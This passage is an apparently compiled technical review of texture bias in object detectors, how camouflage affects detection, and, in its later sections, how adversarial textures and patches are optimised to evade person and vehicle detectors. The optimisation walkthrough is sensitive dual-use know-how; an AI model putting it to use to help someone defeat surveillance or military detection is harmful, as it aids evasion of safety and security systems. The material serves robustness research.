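Cue-conflict images, despite their flaws, are still needed to predict what a print will do, because they are closer than the two newer tests to the situation a print creates. A horse in a giraffe print presents shape and texture cues together, and they disagree. The suppression test measures how well a network performs without a cue, and Kim and colleagues measure how well it uses a cue shown alone. A network with no general preference for texture could still label the horse by its print if the print is the stronger cue in that image.

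More recent work still finds a texture preference in conflict tests. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard vision networks mostly followed the texture on a set of small conflict images, and training them with language guidance shifted their answers toward shape. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports a similar shift with a different training method, but treats it as a change in preference, not proof that the network relies less on texture.

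### Do the results hold for detectors?

A detector must place a box and choose a label, and texture may affect the two tasks differently. Cao and Johnson (2021), in *Inverting and Understanding Object Detectors*, repainted the objects in COCO's validation photographs and left the backgrounds unchanged. RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN gave the repainted objects lower scores, with the sharpest drops for large objects, but the boxes fitted about as well as before, and some fitted slightly better. Cao and Johnson infer that detectors use texture mainly to label an object and its outline mainly to locate it.

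If that holds for printed coats, the typical failure would be a well-placed box with a low score or a wrong label.

Theodoridis, Hofmann and colleagues ran a much larger test on 68 models in *Trapped in texture bias?* (2024). Most were instance segmentation models, which trace each object's outline as well as naming it. They repainted COCO objects with textures from random paintings and measured how much of its original AP each model kept. They also ran the images through the same software without adding a new texture, to see how much harm the processing alone did.

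| What the software changed | AP kept after processing only | AP kept with full new texture |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 58% | 18% |
| Objects only | 72% | 47% |
| Objects only, large objects | 87% | 56% |

Averaged across model families, the models lost 44% of their AP on large objects, of which 13 percentage points came from the processing and 31 from the new texture. The models did much better when the background stayed unchanged, partly because the objects kept a clear outline.

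Random paintings do not systematically resemble any COCO class, so most of the loss from the new texture probably reflects unfamiliarity. This result is much stronger evidence than the photograph of an elephant that kept its label under both animal prints, because an unfamiliar surface may leave many objects correctly labelled and still reduce performance considerably over a whole dataset.

*Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021) offers a more direct sign that detectors can ignore overall shape. In one example, a detector had mislabelled a shark as an airplane. The researchers swapped patches of the image inside the bounding box until the shape was barely recognisable, and the detector still labelled it "airplane".

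Changing an object's surface can therefore hurt detectors as well as classifiers, though the exact figures for classifiers don't carry over to detectors. Theodoridis and colleagues found that the model's design mattered a good deal, while how its backbone was pretrained made little difference, so a classifier's shape bias is a poor predictor of how a detector built on it will behave. The YOLO models they tested were versions 3 and 4, which are much older than the YOLOv8 and YOLOv11 models that mislabelled the horse.

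Training detectors to rely on shape has had mixed results. In *Shape-biased Texture Agnostic Representations for Improved Textureless and Metallic Object Detection* (2024), this training improved Faster R-CNN's mAP by 11.37% on a set of images of metallic objects but reduced RetinaNet's by 7.91%.

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, need their own tests. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that they do not simply inherit the texture or shape bias of the network that processes the image. It also found that the wording of the prompt can shift the bias in some of them. Kim and colleagues found a shape preference in all three versions of OpenCLIP that they tested, although the cue-conflict images showed no clear preference across those models. Detectors built on image-and-caption training might therefore resist prints better than older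 ones, but these experiments tested classification, not detection.

### What each account predicts for a printed coat

Suppose a horse wears a giraffe-print coat that leaves its head and legs bare. If a detector relies on surface texture, the print should make a "giraffe" label more likely. If it relies on local shape, the horse's ears, muzzle and hooves should support the correct label, but the edges of the printed patches, which the detector has learned from real giraffes, may support "giraffe". A "giraffe" label alone therefore cannot show whether the detector relied on texture or local shape.

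Whether a bold print is texture or shape depends partly on the definition. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region with the same statistics throughout, which would include a repeating pattern of patches, including their edges. Burgert and colleagues' filter preserves strong edges, so it would remove a giraffe's fine hair but probably keep the outlines of its patches. Their finding that networks cope well without texture is mostly about fine detail, so it does not imply that networks would ignore a giraffe print.

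Changing the edges and the colours of the print separately would help to distinguish the two accounts:

| Coat on the horse's body | If surface texture matters most | If local shape matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, in the print's average colour | Score falls because the normal coat is hidden | Little change, because the head and legs are visible |
| Giraffe print with blurred edges | Still pulls the label toward "giraffe" | Much weaker than the sharp print |
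| Outlines of the patches on the horse's own colour | Weaker than the full print | Nearly as strong as the full print |

A detector that relied on the overall outline would be largely unaffected by all three coats, unless the coat changed the animal's silhouette.

A sharp print most likely acts both as texture and as false local shape. Burgert and colleagues' results suggest that the false contours matter most for older CNNs with basic training. If so, giraffe patches or zebra stripes should disrupt detection more than a soft, blotchy pattern in the same colours.

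The print's effect should also depend on distance. If the horse is 400 pixels long in the image, a giraffe patch a tenth of that length is 40 pixels wide, large enough for its outline to act as a shape. From five times as far away, the patch is 8 pixels wide and blends into the finer texture. Cao and Johnson found that detectors rely less on texture for small objects and more on overall shape and context, so the print should have less influence at that distance. Cheetah spots are smaller than giraffe patches, so they should stop acting as separate shapes at a shorter distance.

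## Camouflage that was not designed against the detector

Most camouflage is older than object detectors. Animal coats evolved to deceive predators or prey, and armies developed their patterns to deceive human observers. Detectors can still fail on both because they use some of the same cues as eyes, such as outlines and contrast with the background. The camouflage may be unfamiliar to the detector, like a giraffe print on a horse. But it can also hide details that any observer would need, and more training cannot recover information that is missing from the image.

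### Background matching, disruptive coloration and dazzle

In background matching, an animal has the colour, brightness and pattern of its surroundings. In *Finding a signal hidden among noise*, Galloway, Green and colleagues (2020) explain that this weakens the signal a predator looks for. But according to *Disruptive coloration and binocular disparity*, small breaks in the pattern at the body's edge can still reveal the animal's shape, even when the textures match well.

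How well a texture matches its background also depends on where the observer stands. In *GANmouflage*, Guo, Collins and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to compute textures that hide 3D objects in photographed scenes from human viewers. They point out that no single texture can hide an object perfectly from every viewpoint, because the background changes.

Disruptive colouration breaks up an animal's outline. Some patches blend into the background, so parts of the true edge disappear, while contrasting patches create false edges inside the body. *Disruptive Colouration and Perceptual Grouping* describes the result as a set of apparently unrelated objects. A predator may see the pieces without recognising an animal. *Dissociating the effect of disruptive colouration on localisation and identification* gives the leopard's coat as an example.

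In the First World War, the British and American navies painted ships in dazzle, a camouflage of bold geometric shapes meant to mislead submarine crews rather than hide the ship. Crews would misjudge its speed, heading and type, and miss with their torpedoes. The evidence that dazzle worked is weaker than its fame suggests. In 1919 Leo Blodgett, a student at MIT, reported that dazzle patterns on model ships caused errors of up to about 60° in perceived heading. Meese and Strong (2025) reanalysed his data in *Blodgett's (1919) “Ship camouflage” 105 years on* and found that the patterns twisted the perceived heading by only about 7°. A larger error, of roughly 19° to 23° toward the horizon, occurred with or without dazzle. *Dazzle camouflage*, a 2024 study, found the same two effects and reports that the error toward the horizon typically cancelled the benefit of the twist. The claim about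 speed has some support. Scott-Samuel, Baddeley and colleagues (2011) found in *Dazzle Camouflage Affects Speed Perception* that dazzle can distort perceived speed, mainly when the target moves fast.

| Camouflage | Cue it removes or falsifies | What an observer can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Background matching | Removes the contrast between the surface and its surroundings | Breaks in the pattern at the edge, shadows, movement |
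| Disruptive coloration | Hides parts of the true outline and adds false edges | Individual patches, if the observer can group them into a body |
| Dazzle | Falsifies speed, heading and shape | The object's presence, which is obvious |

Dazzle is largely meant to make a target's speed and heading hard to judge, and a detector that processes single images estimates neither. The bold edges might still disrupt the target's outline. *Deep Learning in Concealed Dense Prediction* (Zhao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) classes zebra stripes as dazzle because of their effect in motion. But if zebra stripes on a truck confuse a detector, the cause is more likely to be the false edges or the resemblance to a zebra.

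A coat pattern can also lose part of its function on a different object. A giraffe print on a horse in a green field doesn't match the background, but it still creates false edges, makes the horse look unfamiliar and gives it some resemblance to a giraffe.

### Camouflaged military vehicles

In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) at the Dutch research organisation TNO tested a current detector on photographs of real camouflaged vehicles. The detector, GroundingDINO, takes its class names as text. The researchers fine-tuned it on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles of 15 types, then tested it on seven of those types, using 190 photographs of plain vehicles and 303 of camouflaged ones.

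On a scale of 0 to 100, mAP was 86.6 for the plain vehicles and 56.8 for the camouflaged ones. These figures are averages over three training runs and over IoU requirements from 0.50 to 0.95. The loss depended on the type of camouflage:

- With foliage, such as branches laid over the vehicle, mAP was 54.1 (93 photographs).
- With netting, it was 60.4 (141 photographs).
- With multi-spectral camouflage, which is meant to work against infrared and other sensors as well as the eye, it was 75.4 (69 photographs).

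Stein and colleagues attribute the difference to the cues that each type of camouflage affects. Foliage and nets cover parts of the vehicle and break up its silhouette, while multi-spectral camouflage mainly changes the surface and leaves most edges and contours visible. On this reading, hiding the outline impairs detection more than changing the surface does. Burgert and colleagues similarly found that a basic ResNet-50 lost more accuracy when shuffling broke up the parts of objects than when a filter smoothed their texture.

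However, the three types may differ mostly in how much of the vehicle they hide. Foliage and nets hide the surface as well as the outline, and Stein and colleagues mention that real multi-spectral camouflage tends to cover parts of the wheels and barrel. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test, on the same vehicles, a painted pattern that covers nothing and a cover that changes only the silhouette.

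The vehicle types also differed. Foliage and netting appeared on all seven, but Stein and colleagues found multi-spectral photographs of only four: the CV90, Fennek, Leopard 2 and M1A2. The missing types include the PzH 2000 and the M109, two self-propelled howitzers that a detector could easily confuse. Stein and colleagues don't report a separate score for these four types without camouflage. If the four are easier to tell apart than all seven, the 11-point fall understates the harm from multi-spectral camouflage.

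The multi-spectral score comes from 69 photographs of four vehicle types, so a few unusual images could shift it noticeably. The study's error margins (2.6 points either way for this score) reflect only variation between training runs, not this uncertainty.

The 30-point drop includes vehicles that the detector found but mislabeled, as well as vehicles it missed. Stein and colleagues do not count the two separately, but their description suggests that mislabels were more common. Most of the photographs were close-ups taken from the ground, in which the vehicles remained clearly visible, but six of the seven types were hard to tell apart because they have the same basic layout of hull, tracks, turret and barrel. A detector that only had to report "vehicle" might have lost far less. Stein and colleagues tested no other detector and acknowledge that their results may not carry over to different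 designs.

### Retraining with synthetic camouflage

Stein and colleagues then tried to make the detector more robust without training it on any real camouflaged vehicles. They gave the training photographs to two image-editing models, Qwen Image Edit 2509 and Flux.2 Dev, with written instructions to add foliage, netting or multi-spectral camouflage. Each model produced 1,080 edited images. They repeated the original photographs so that the edited images made up 25% of the training data.

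As a control, they drew black bars across the training photographs, covering 20% to 40% of each image. The bars hide parts of the vehicle but look nothing like camouflage. The table gives mAP for each version of the detector.

| Test photographs | Original training | 25% with black bars | 25% edited by Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No camouflage | 86.6 | 87.5 | 87.7 |
| All camouflage | 56.8 | 62.6 | 69.9 |
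| Foliage | 54.1 | 58.6 | 74.2 |
| Netting | 60.4 | 68.5 | 74.8 |
| Multi-spectral | 75.4 | 71.2 | 70.9 |

Qwen's edits recovered 13.1 of the 29.8 points lost to camouflage, or 44%, and the black bars recovered 19%. Some of the benefit therefore comes from training on partly hidden vehicles, regardless of what hides them. Realistic camouflage adds more, but only if the edits are good. Flux's images, which often matched the instructions less closely, raised the score to just 61.4. Performance on plain vehicles stayed about the same with every method at this share of edited images.

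Multi-spectral camouflage was the exception, as both methods in the table lowered its score. Stein and colleagues attribute the poor result with Qwen to the model drawing this camouflage badly, probably because it had seen very few examples. After they fine-tuned Qwen on 14 pairs of images, each showing a vehicle with and without the camouflage, the detector's multi-spectral score rose to 76.5. It reached 79.8 when edited images made up half of the training data, but the score for all camouflage then fell to 64.9. With only three runs per method, the gain of 4.4 points over the original 75.4 may be partly chance. Using black bars instead of realistic camouflage gave a score of 77.3 at the same 50% share.

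Adding more synthetic images did not always help. A detector trained only on images edited by Flux scored 30.0 on camouflaged vehicles and 28.4 on plain ones, because it learned quirks of the edited images that real photographs lack. The 25% share was the one that scored best on the test photographs, out of those tried, so the 69.9 may be slightly too high.

These results suggest that an unfamiliar pattern keeps its full effect only until someone retrains the detector. The developers do not have to wait for photographs of the pattern in use if an image-editing model can draw it from a description. Giraffe and zebra prints should be easy to draw this way, since pictures of both animals are common, though Stein and colleagues did not test them. A new or specialised pattern will probably stay effective longer, but perhaps only until the developers have found a dozen or so examples.

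After retraining, there was still a gap of 17.8 points between camouflaged and plain vehicles. Better synthetic images might close some of it. The rest may exist because the branches and nets physically cover barrels, wheels and other details, and that part of the effect would persist even with better training. An animal print covers an object's surface but doesn't hide its shape, so most of its effect probably comes from being unfamiliar to the detector or resembling something else, and training can reduce both.

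### A detector compared with human observers

Camouflage that works on people need not work equally well on detectors. In *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment*, Van der Burg, Toet and colleagues (2025) compared YOLOv4-tiny, a small, fast model several generations old, with six people, two of whom were co-authors.

In the main experiment, the researchers pasted a picture of a man into two photographs, one of sand and bushes and one of an urban scene in Amsterdam. They placed him at many positions and made him smaller with distance. His suit was either one plain colour or a fractal pattern, which has random blotches of many sizes, as natural scenes do. They took each suit's colours from one of the two scenes and made each suit with and without shading.

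The score was the detector's confidence that the man was a person, or 0 if it drew no box. The confidence threshold was only 0.0001, so the detector kept boxes that ordinary software would discard. The average scores therefore do not show how often it would miss the man in normal use.

Participants saw 64 of the images, four times each. They pressed a key as soon as they found the man, which gave a search time. They then showed the largest angle at which they could look away from him and still recognise a person out of the corner of their eye. A larger angle means the man is more conspicuous.

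The detector was generally less confident in images where people took longer to find the man. Its confidence had a correlation of −0.65 with search time and 0.76 with conspicuity. Its average confidence was 0.63 when the suit's colours came from the surrounding scene and 0.77 when they came from the other scene. People also took longer to find suits whose colours matched the scene.

Pattern affected the detector's confidence more than colour did. Average confidence was 0.55 for the fractal suits and 0.85 for the plain ones. One figure behind these averages may be a misprint. Van der Burg and colleagues give 0.46 for the plain suit in bush colours against the bushes, but if the four combinations of plain suit and scene count equally, the value must be about 0.75 to produce an average of 0.85.

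The correlations probably exaggerate how well the detector predicts the effect of a suit. People and detectors both have more trouble with a small, distant figure, so distance alone would produce some agreement. The study does not report the correlations with the man's size held constant.

In another experiment, the researchers filmed a soldier in a Dutch woodland uniform walking through a forest. The detector found him in the vast majority of frames, but did worse when he knelt or stood partly behind a tree. The same six people viewed 14 of the frames. The detector's confidence had a correlation of 0.58 with conspicuity but no significant relation to search time, which varied little because the soldier was easy to find in every frame.

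Against the bushes, the detector's scores for the fractal suit with bush colours were generally low. In the urban scene, it gave lower scores to a man in this suit when he was near than when he was far away, although detection normally gets easier as a person gets nearer. People had no such difficulty in the urban scene, where they found the suits in bush colours faster (0.86 seconds on average) than the suits in urban colours (0.94 seconds).

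Van der Burg and colleagues suggest that the suit's dark, high-contrast blotches broke up the shape of the body, an effect called disruptive coloration. From nearby, an arm could seem to be missing, and the dark areas hid the shading that would have helped to reveal it. From far away, the blotches were too small to have this effect. The suit's disruptive coloration worked better on the detector than on people, who can recognise a person from fewer visible parts. The difference between near and far supports the expectation that a print's patches act as false shapes mainly at short distances.

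The experiment used one man in one pose and two backgrounds, so it can't establish how common the problem is. The other fractal suit, in urban colours, did not show the same reversal, which suggests that the cause was strong contrast rather than fractal patterns in general. Nobody optimised either pattern against YOLO, but one substantially lowered its scores, so tests of optimised textures need reference patterns such as Voronoi mosaics.

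### Errors under natural changes of appearance

Camouflage is one of many ways an object can differ from a detector's training photographs. *COCO-O* (2023) introduced a benchmark of such differences for detectors trained on COCO. According to *Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (2024), it has 6,782 images from the internet in six groups: weather, paintings, handmade objects, cartoons, tattoos and sketches.

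Among the more than 100 detectors tested in *COCO-O*, those built on transformers were more vulnerable to these changes than traditional designs. The results do not isolate the effect of texture, because a cartoon horse differs from a photographed one in its shape and surroundings as well as its surface. *OOD-CV-v2* (2023) sorts 7,983 test images by whether the context, pose, shape, texture or weather is unusual, so these factors can be tested separately.

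Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, built a benchmark that changes an object's surroundings but not its appearance. They evaluated five detectors, including YOLO26 and RF-DETR. In one test, they moved objects from single-object COCO photographs to new natural backgrounds. At a threshold of 0.25, the number of missed objects rose by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector, while false positives fell by 33% to 61%. The detectors mostly missed objects rather than mislabelling them, and Zlotnikov and colleagues report the same pattern on COCO-O. The detectors seemed to form fewer usable candidate boxes, and boxes that fell just below the threshold did not account for most of the misses.

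In the TNO study, Stein and colleagues collected their test photographs from the web, so the camouflaged vehicles may have stood in different kinds of places from the plain ones. Some of the 30-point loss could therefore come from the surroundings, although close-up photographs include less background that could affect the detector. Photographing the same vehicle in the same place with and without camouflage would show how much of the loss the camouflage causes.

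The detector's design also makes a large difference. *SULAND v2* (2026), a benchmark for finding landmines on the ground, tests detectors on images like their training data and on images from changed conditions. Every detector was less accurate on the second set, and most YOLO models were among the more sensitive to the change. RF-DETR-L held up best. Its mAP at an IoU of 0.50 fell from 0.880 to 0.799, and its average over stricter IoU thresholds barely changed, from 0.631 to 0.623. An error rate measured on one detector is therefore a poor estimate for another.

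### Why a wrong label can have a high score

Unfamiliar images often cause misses, but the horse in giraffe print got a wrong label with a confidence of 0.89. A simplified version of the detector's last step shows how this can happen. For each class, the network adds up the evidence in the box and converts the total to a score:

z = b + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Each f is the strength of a visual feature, such as a patchy coat or a hoof. Each w is the weight that the class learned to give that feature, and b is a constant. Suppose that the features of a horse contribute the following amounts (the numbers are invented):

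| | "Horse", plain coat | "Horse", giraffe print | "Giraffe", plain coat | "Giraffe", giraffe print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Head and legs | +2 | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Coat | +2 | 0 | 0 | +4 |
| Total (z) | 3 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| Score | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The print removes the evidence that a normal coat gave for "horse" and adds strong evidence for "giraffe", which becomes the top label at 0.88. The calculation does not check whether a horse's head and a giraffe's patches ever appeared together in the training images, and the label set has no entry for "unfamiliar object". If the printed patches are bolder than those of any giraffe in the training images, the coat's contribution can exceed +4, which raises the "giraffe" score further.

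Good calibration on COCO offers little protection, because COCO does not contain horses in giraffe print.

In *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026) address this kind of overconfidence by running a detector several times on the same image, each time skipping a random selection of the network's internal blocks. If the results vary a lot between runs, the detector is uncertain, even if a single run gave a high score. Their method produced slightly better calibrated scores than an older technique based on the same idea. They did not test it on animal prints, and it would not help if the detector relied on the patches and output "giraffe" in every run.

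Whether an unfamiliar surface causes a miss or a confident mislabel probably depends on the detector's other classes. Camouflage netting resembles no COCO class, so it is more likely to lower every score and cause a miss. Stein and colleagues' detector had 15 military vehicle classes, and a howitzer under a net still looks similar to several of them, so a confident mislabel is more likely.

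## How a texture is optimised against a detector

An optimised texture comes from a search for the pattern that lowers a detector's scores most, whereas camouflage nets and fractal suits lowered scores without having been computed for that purpose. The search resembles training a neural network, except that it changes the texture and keeps the detector fixed.

### The optimisation loop

The researchers go through five steps:

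1. Describe the texture with a set of numbers, such as the colour of every pixel.
2. Apply it to an object, either by pasting it into photographs or by wrapping it around a 3D model.
3. Produce images of the object with many different views, lighting conditions and backgrounds.
4. Run the detector on these images and read its scores for the object.
5. Change the numbers slightly so that the scores fall, then return to step 2.

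In a white-box attack, the gradient gives the direction of each change. It lists how fast the score would rise if each number in the texture increased. The update is:

new value = old value − step size × gradient

If a pixel has a brightness of 0.60, its gradient is 0.3 and the step size is 0.01, the new brightness is 0.597. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) describes a common variant that uses only the sign of the gradient, which would move the pixel by the full 0.01, to 0.59. The optimiser resets any value outside the permitted range to the nearest limit.

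Each update changes the texture very little, so the loop runs many times. Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021) went through 614 training photographs 1,000 times to compute a patch that looks like a dog (*Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*).

### The objective

The quantity that the loop tries to minimise is the objective. Papers differ in the details, but a general version is:

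E[ℓ(D(R(T, v, l, b)))] + λ₁S(T) + λ₂P(T) + λ₃N(T)

- T is the texture.
- v, l and b are a view, a lighting condition and a background, all chosen at random.
- R is the renderer, which turns these into an image.
- D is the detector, and ℓ is the detection loss, which reduces the detector's output to one number, such as the highest "person" score.
- E is the expectation, or average, over all the random choices.
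- S, P and N are penalties for rough texture, unprintable colours and unnatural appearance.
- λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ are weights that set how much each penalty counts.

Averaging over random conditions is called expectation over transformations. In *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, Hu, Chu and colleagues credit it to Athalye and colleagues, who used it to make a 3D-printed turtle that fools an image classifier. Without the average, the search could find a pattern that works in one image but fails when the camera moves slightly. Each update averages over a small random sample of conditions because no computer can cover them all.

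The sampled conditions should include whatever will happen to the real object. In *3D Invisible Cloak*, Xue, He and colleagues (2020) vary the size, rotation and brightness of a clothing patch and add random noise. They also simulate wrinkles, the curve of the body, changes in viewing angle and objects that cover part of the patch.

The smoothness penalty S, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

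S(T) = Σ √((Tᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − Tᵢ,ⱼ)² + (Tᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − Tᵢ,ⱼ)²)

Here Tᵢ,ⱼ is the pixel in row i and column j. Fine speckle gets a high penalty and large areas of one colour get a low one. The penalty helps because printers and cameras blur fine detail, so an attack that depends on single pixels is unlikely to work once the texture is printed and photographed.

For printable colour, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, measure how far each pixel is from the nearest colour that a printer can produce:

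P(T) = Σ (smallest distance from the pixel's colour to any printable colour)

Hu, Chu and colleagues instead calibrate the colours in the simulation to match how they look on printed fabric.

The penalty N can take several forms. *Differential Evolution based Dual Adversarial Camouflage* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2022) first computes a texture that matches the background. It then optimises part of that texture against the detector and penalises the squared difference from the original colours.

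### Choosing the detection loss

An average can favour a texture that fails badly from one side. Suppose that two textures get these scores from three views:

| | Texture A | Texture B |
|---|---|---|
| View 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| View 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| View 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Mean | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Highest | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Mean of the squares | 0.28 | 0.16 |

Texture A has the lower mean score, but at a threshold of 0.5 the detector finds A from the third view and never finds B. Minimising the highest score, or the mean of the squared scores, would select B instead. The better choice depends on the threshold, because at the default of 0.25 the detector finds B from every view and A from only one.

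Hu, Chu and colleagues average the scores across angles but render high-scoring angles more often. If they chose each angle in proportion to its score, texture A's average would rise to 0.75 and texture B's would stay at 0.40, so the search would favour B.

The detector scores many candidate boxes for one object in an image, so the attacker must also choose which box's score to lower. Hu, Kung and colleagues choose the box with the highest product of objectness and "person" score. Once that product falls below another box's, the next update targets the other box. Hu, Chu and colleagues choose the box that overlaps the person most.

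Faster R-CNN proposes candidate boxes before it labels them, so an attack can also target the proposals. In *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019), Huang, Gao and colleagues first reduce the number of usable proposals, then attack the labels and shapes of the boxes. They found that misleading the classifier alone did not work well enough, because the attack had to fool it on too many candidates at once.

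The loss also determines whether an attack has to prevent detection altogether or can succeed by causing a wrong label. If it lowers only the "person" score, the detector can still report another class. Xue and colleagues found that their patches hid people but were labelled "teddy bear" or "kite", so they changed the objective to remove those labels too. For vehicles, *ACTIVE* (Suryanto et al., 2023) lowers the scores of all valid classes.

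### Why a flat patch fails from the side

A patch on someone's chest appears at full width only when the person faces the camera. When the person turns by an angle a, the patch's apparent width is cos(a) times its full width, so it halves at 60° and disappears at 90°. From behind, only ordinary cloth is visible. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, warn of "catastrophic drops" in success when the viewing angle changes, and cover the whole garment with a repeating pattern instead.

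A patch can lose most of its effect when it is made smaller. Hu, Kung and colleagues measured AP for "person" on a scale of 0 to 100, where 100 means the patch has no effect. When they reduced a patch from 0.2 to 0.1 of the size of the person's box, AP with YOLOv4-tiny rose from 17.3 to 74.6.

A turn also squeezes the pattern in one direction, which changes the shapes the detector responds to. One patch by Hu, Kung and colleagues gave an AP of 8.7 when flat and 26.3 under simulated turns. Including the turns in the optimisation did not help, and AP was 27.8. They suspect that the range of pictures they searched was too narrow to contain a patch that works under every transformation. Optimisation also can't help when the camera can't see the patch.

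*Supplemental Materials for Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (2021) reports that, outdoors, the detector found a person wearing the adversarial patch on a real shirt 51% of the time when the person faced the camera and 82% when the person turned.

### What differentiable rendering adds

A texture has to cover the object to work from every side, and optimising it requires working out which part of the texture appears in each camera view. Researchers can calculate this with a mesh, a 3D model made of small triangles. For each pixel, the renderer finds the nearest triangle along the line of sight and looks up the matching point on the texture map, a flat picture of the surface.

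A differentiable renderer also calculates how each pixel would change if the texture changed. *RAUCA*, a method for vehicle camouflage, uses this link to carry gradients from the detector's score back to the surface of the car. The calculation is the chain rule:

effect of a texture point on the score = Σ (effect of the pixel on the score × share of the pixel's colour that comes from the point)

The effect of a texture point on the detector's score is the sum of its effects through all the pixels in which it appears. Suppose a pixel takes 70% of its colour from one point and 30% from a neighbouring point, and brightening the pixel by one unit would raise the score by 0.010. Through this pixel, brightening the first point by one unit would raise the score by 0.007, and brightening the second by 0.003. A point on the far side of the object has no effect on the image, so the optimiser can improve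 it only by using other views.

Clothes are harder to model than cars because they stretch and fold. The texture map of a T-shirt consists of flat pieces of cloth, and two points that meet at a seam can be far apart on the map. If the software shifts the map to imitate movement, colours from the back can appear on the sleeves. Hu, Chu and colleagues therefore use a second map that keeps neighbouring points together. They distort this map, then convert the result back to the first map, which they can print and sew. In simulation, a texture optimised without these distortions lost much of its effect as the clothes deformed more.

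The accuracy of the gradients depends on the accuracy of the simulation. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026) point out in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* that this approach needs precise geometry, camera settings and lighting, which researchers usually have only in a simulator. A texture may exploit details of the simulated car that a real car lacks.

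### When gradients are unavailable

A conventional simulator returns an image but no gradients, and an outside attacker may see only the detector's output. In *CAMOU*, Zhang, Foroosh and colleagues (2019) dealt with both obstacles by training a substitute network to predict the detector's score for a simulated vehicle with a given camouflage. This network replaced both the simulator and the detector.

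CAMOU alternates between training this network and searching for the camouflage with the lowest predicted score. The alternation matters because the network's predictions are reliable only for patterns similar to those it was trained on. When the search reaches a new kind of pattern, new results from the simulator can correct the predictions.

To reproduce CAMOU for a later comparison, Suryanto and colleagues repeated a mosaic of 16 × 16 coloured squares over the whole car. This leaves only 768 numbers to optimise (256 squares with three colour values each), but the pattern can't differ between the door and the roof. *RAUCA* notes that the best-performing methods now use differentiable renderers, so CAMOU is mainly of historical interest for simulated vehicles. Its idea of a substitute network is still useful when the detector's internals are unavailable.

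An evolution strategy tries many small random changes, compares the detector's scores and estimates which direction lowers them, so it needs no substitute network. For example, if raising one number by 0.1 gives a score of 0.62 and lowering it by 0.1 gives 0.58, the estimated slope is 0.04 ÷ 0.2 = 0.2, and the next step should lower the number. *Patch of Invisibility* (2023) applies this method to the input of an image generator. The generator helps because its input is much shorter than the picture it produces. Hu, Kung and colleagues' generator takes 120 numbers and produces a 128 × 128 picture, which has 49,152 colour values.

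Some choices have no gradient even in a white-box attack. Sun and colleagues wanted to repaint only a limited number of triangles on a 3D model, and each triangle is either repainted or not. They chose the triangles with differential evolution, which combines and alters candidate lists and keeps those that work better. They then optimised the colours of the chosen triangles using gradients.

These methods differ in what they need from the detector. Yan and Yin call an attack score-based if it uses confidence scores and decision-based if it uses only the final label. A transfer attack may need no output from the target detector.

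### Ways to keep a texture natural

An optimiser that can set every pixel freely tends to produce bright, strange patterns. Researchers restrict it in four main ways:

| Restriction | What the optimiser changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed palette | Which of a few colours each area gets | Can imitate only patterns with few colours |
| Style reference | Any colour, if the result stays close to a chosen picture or texture | A strict limit leaves little room for the attack |
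| Generative model's latent space | The numbers from which the model draws a picture | The strongest patterns may lie outside what the model can draw |
| Image editing | A model that repaints objects in photographs | Produces an edited photograph, not a pattern for a real surface |

Hu, Chu and colleagues use a **fixed palette**, which suits printed cloth, to imitate military-style camouflage built from irregular polygons. Choosing one colour per pixel is an abrupt step with no useful gradient, so during optimisation they give each pixel a blend of the palette colours, with weights that can change gradually. A temperature setting controls how strongly one colour dominates the blend, and at a low temperature the result is almost a single colour.

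A style reference can be enforced as a strict limit or as a penalty. Huang and colleagues start from a natural image and reset any pixel whose value changes by more than a fixed amount. If the limit is 0.1, a pixel that starts at 0.5 must stay between 0.4 and 0.6. Sun and colleagues use a colour penalty, which lets a pixel change further if this lowers the detector's score enough to outweigh the penalty.

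Sun and colleagues also object that a pattern can look natural in itself and still be easy to notice, such as a picture of a dog on a soldier's jacket. They base their camouflage on the background, so it suits one kind of scene and may stand out in another.

**Image editing** can adapt the texture to each photograph. Fang and colleagues trained an editing model in two stages. In the first, the model learned to repaint vehicles in the style of their surroundings, or of something typical of the scene such as grass or water, while keeping their shading. The second stage added a loss that is lower when the detector treats the vehicle as background. On COCO photographs of vehicles, Faster R-CNN's AP at an IoU of 0.50 fell from 85.6 to 15.0 with the style of the surroundings and to 16.6 with the style of the scene. The baseline was measured on the original photographs, so these drops include any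 effect of the repainting alone.

The method edits each vehicle separately for one viewpoint, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not model 3D geometry or materials. The score therefore does not measure how one paint job would perform as a car drives past.

How natural a pattern looks also depends on how much of the object it covers. Hu, Chu and colleagues asked 93 people to rate T-shirts from 1 (not natural at all) to 7 (very natural). An ordinary design averaged 6.08, common camouflage 5.05, their optimised camouflage 4.89, and Hu, Kung and colleagues' animal-like design 2.54. Hu, Chu and colleagues note that a dog's head repeated all over a shirt looks odd, although a single one is normal.

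### Patches that look like dogs and other animals

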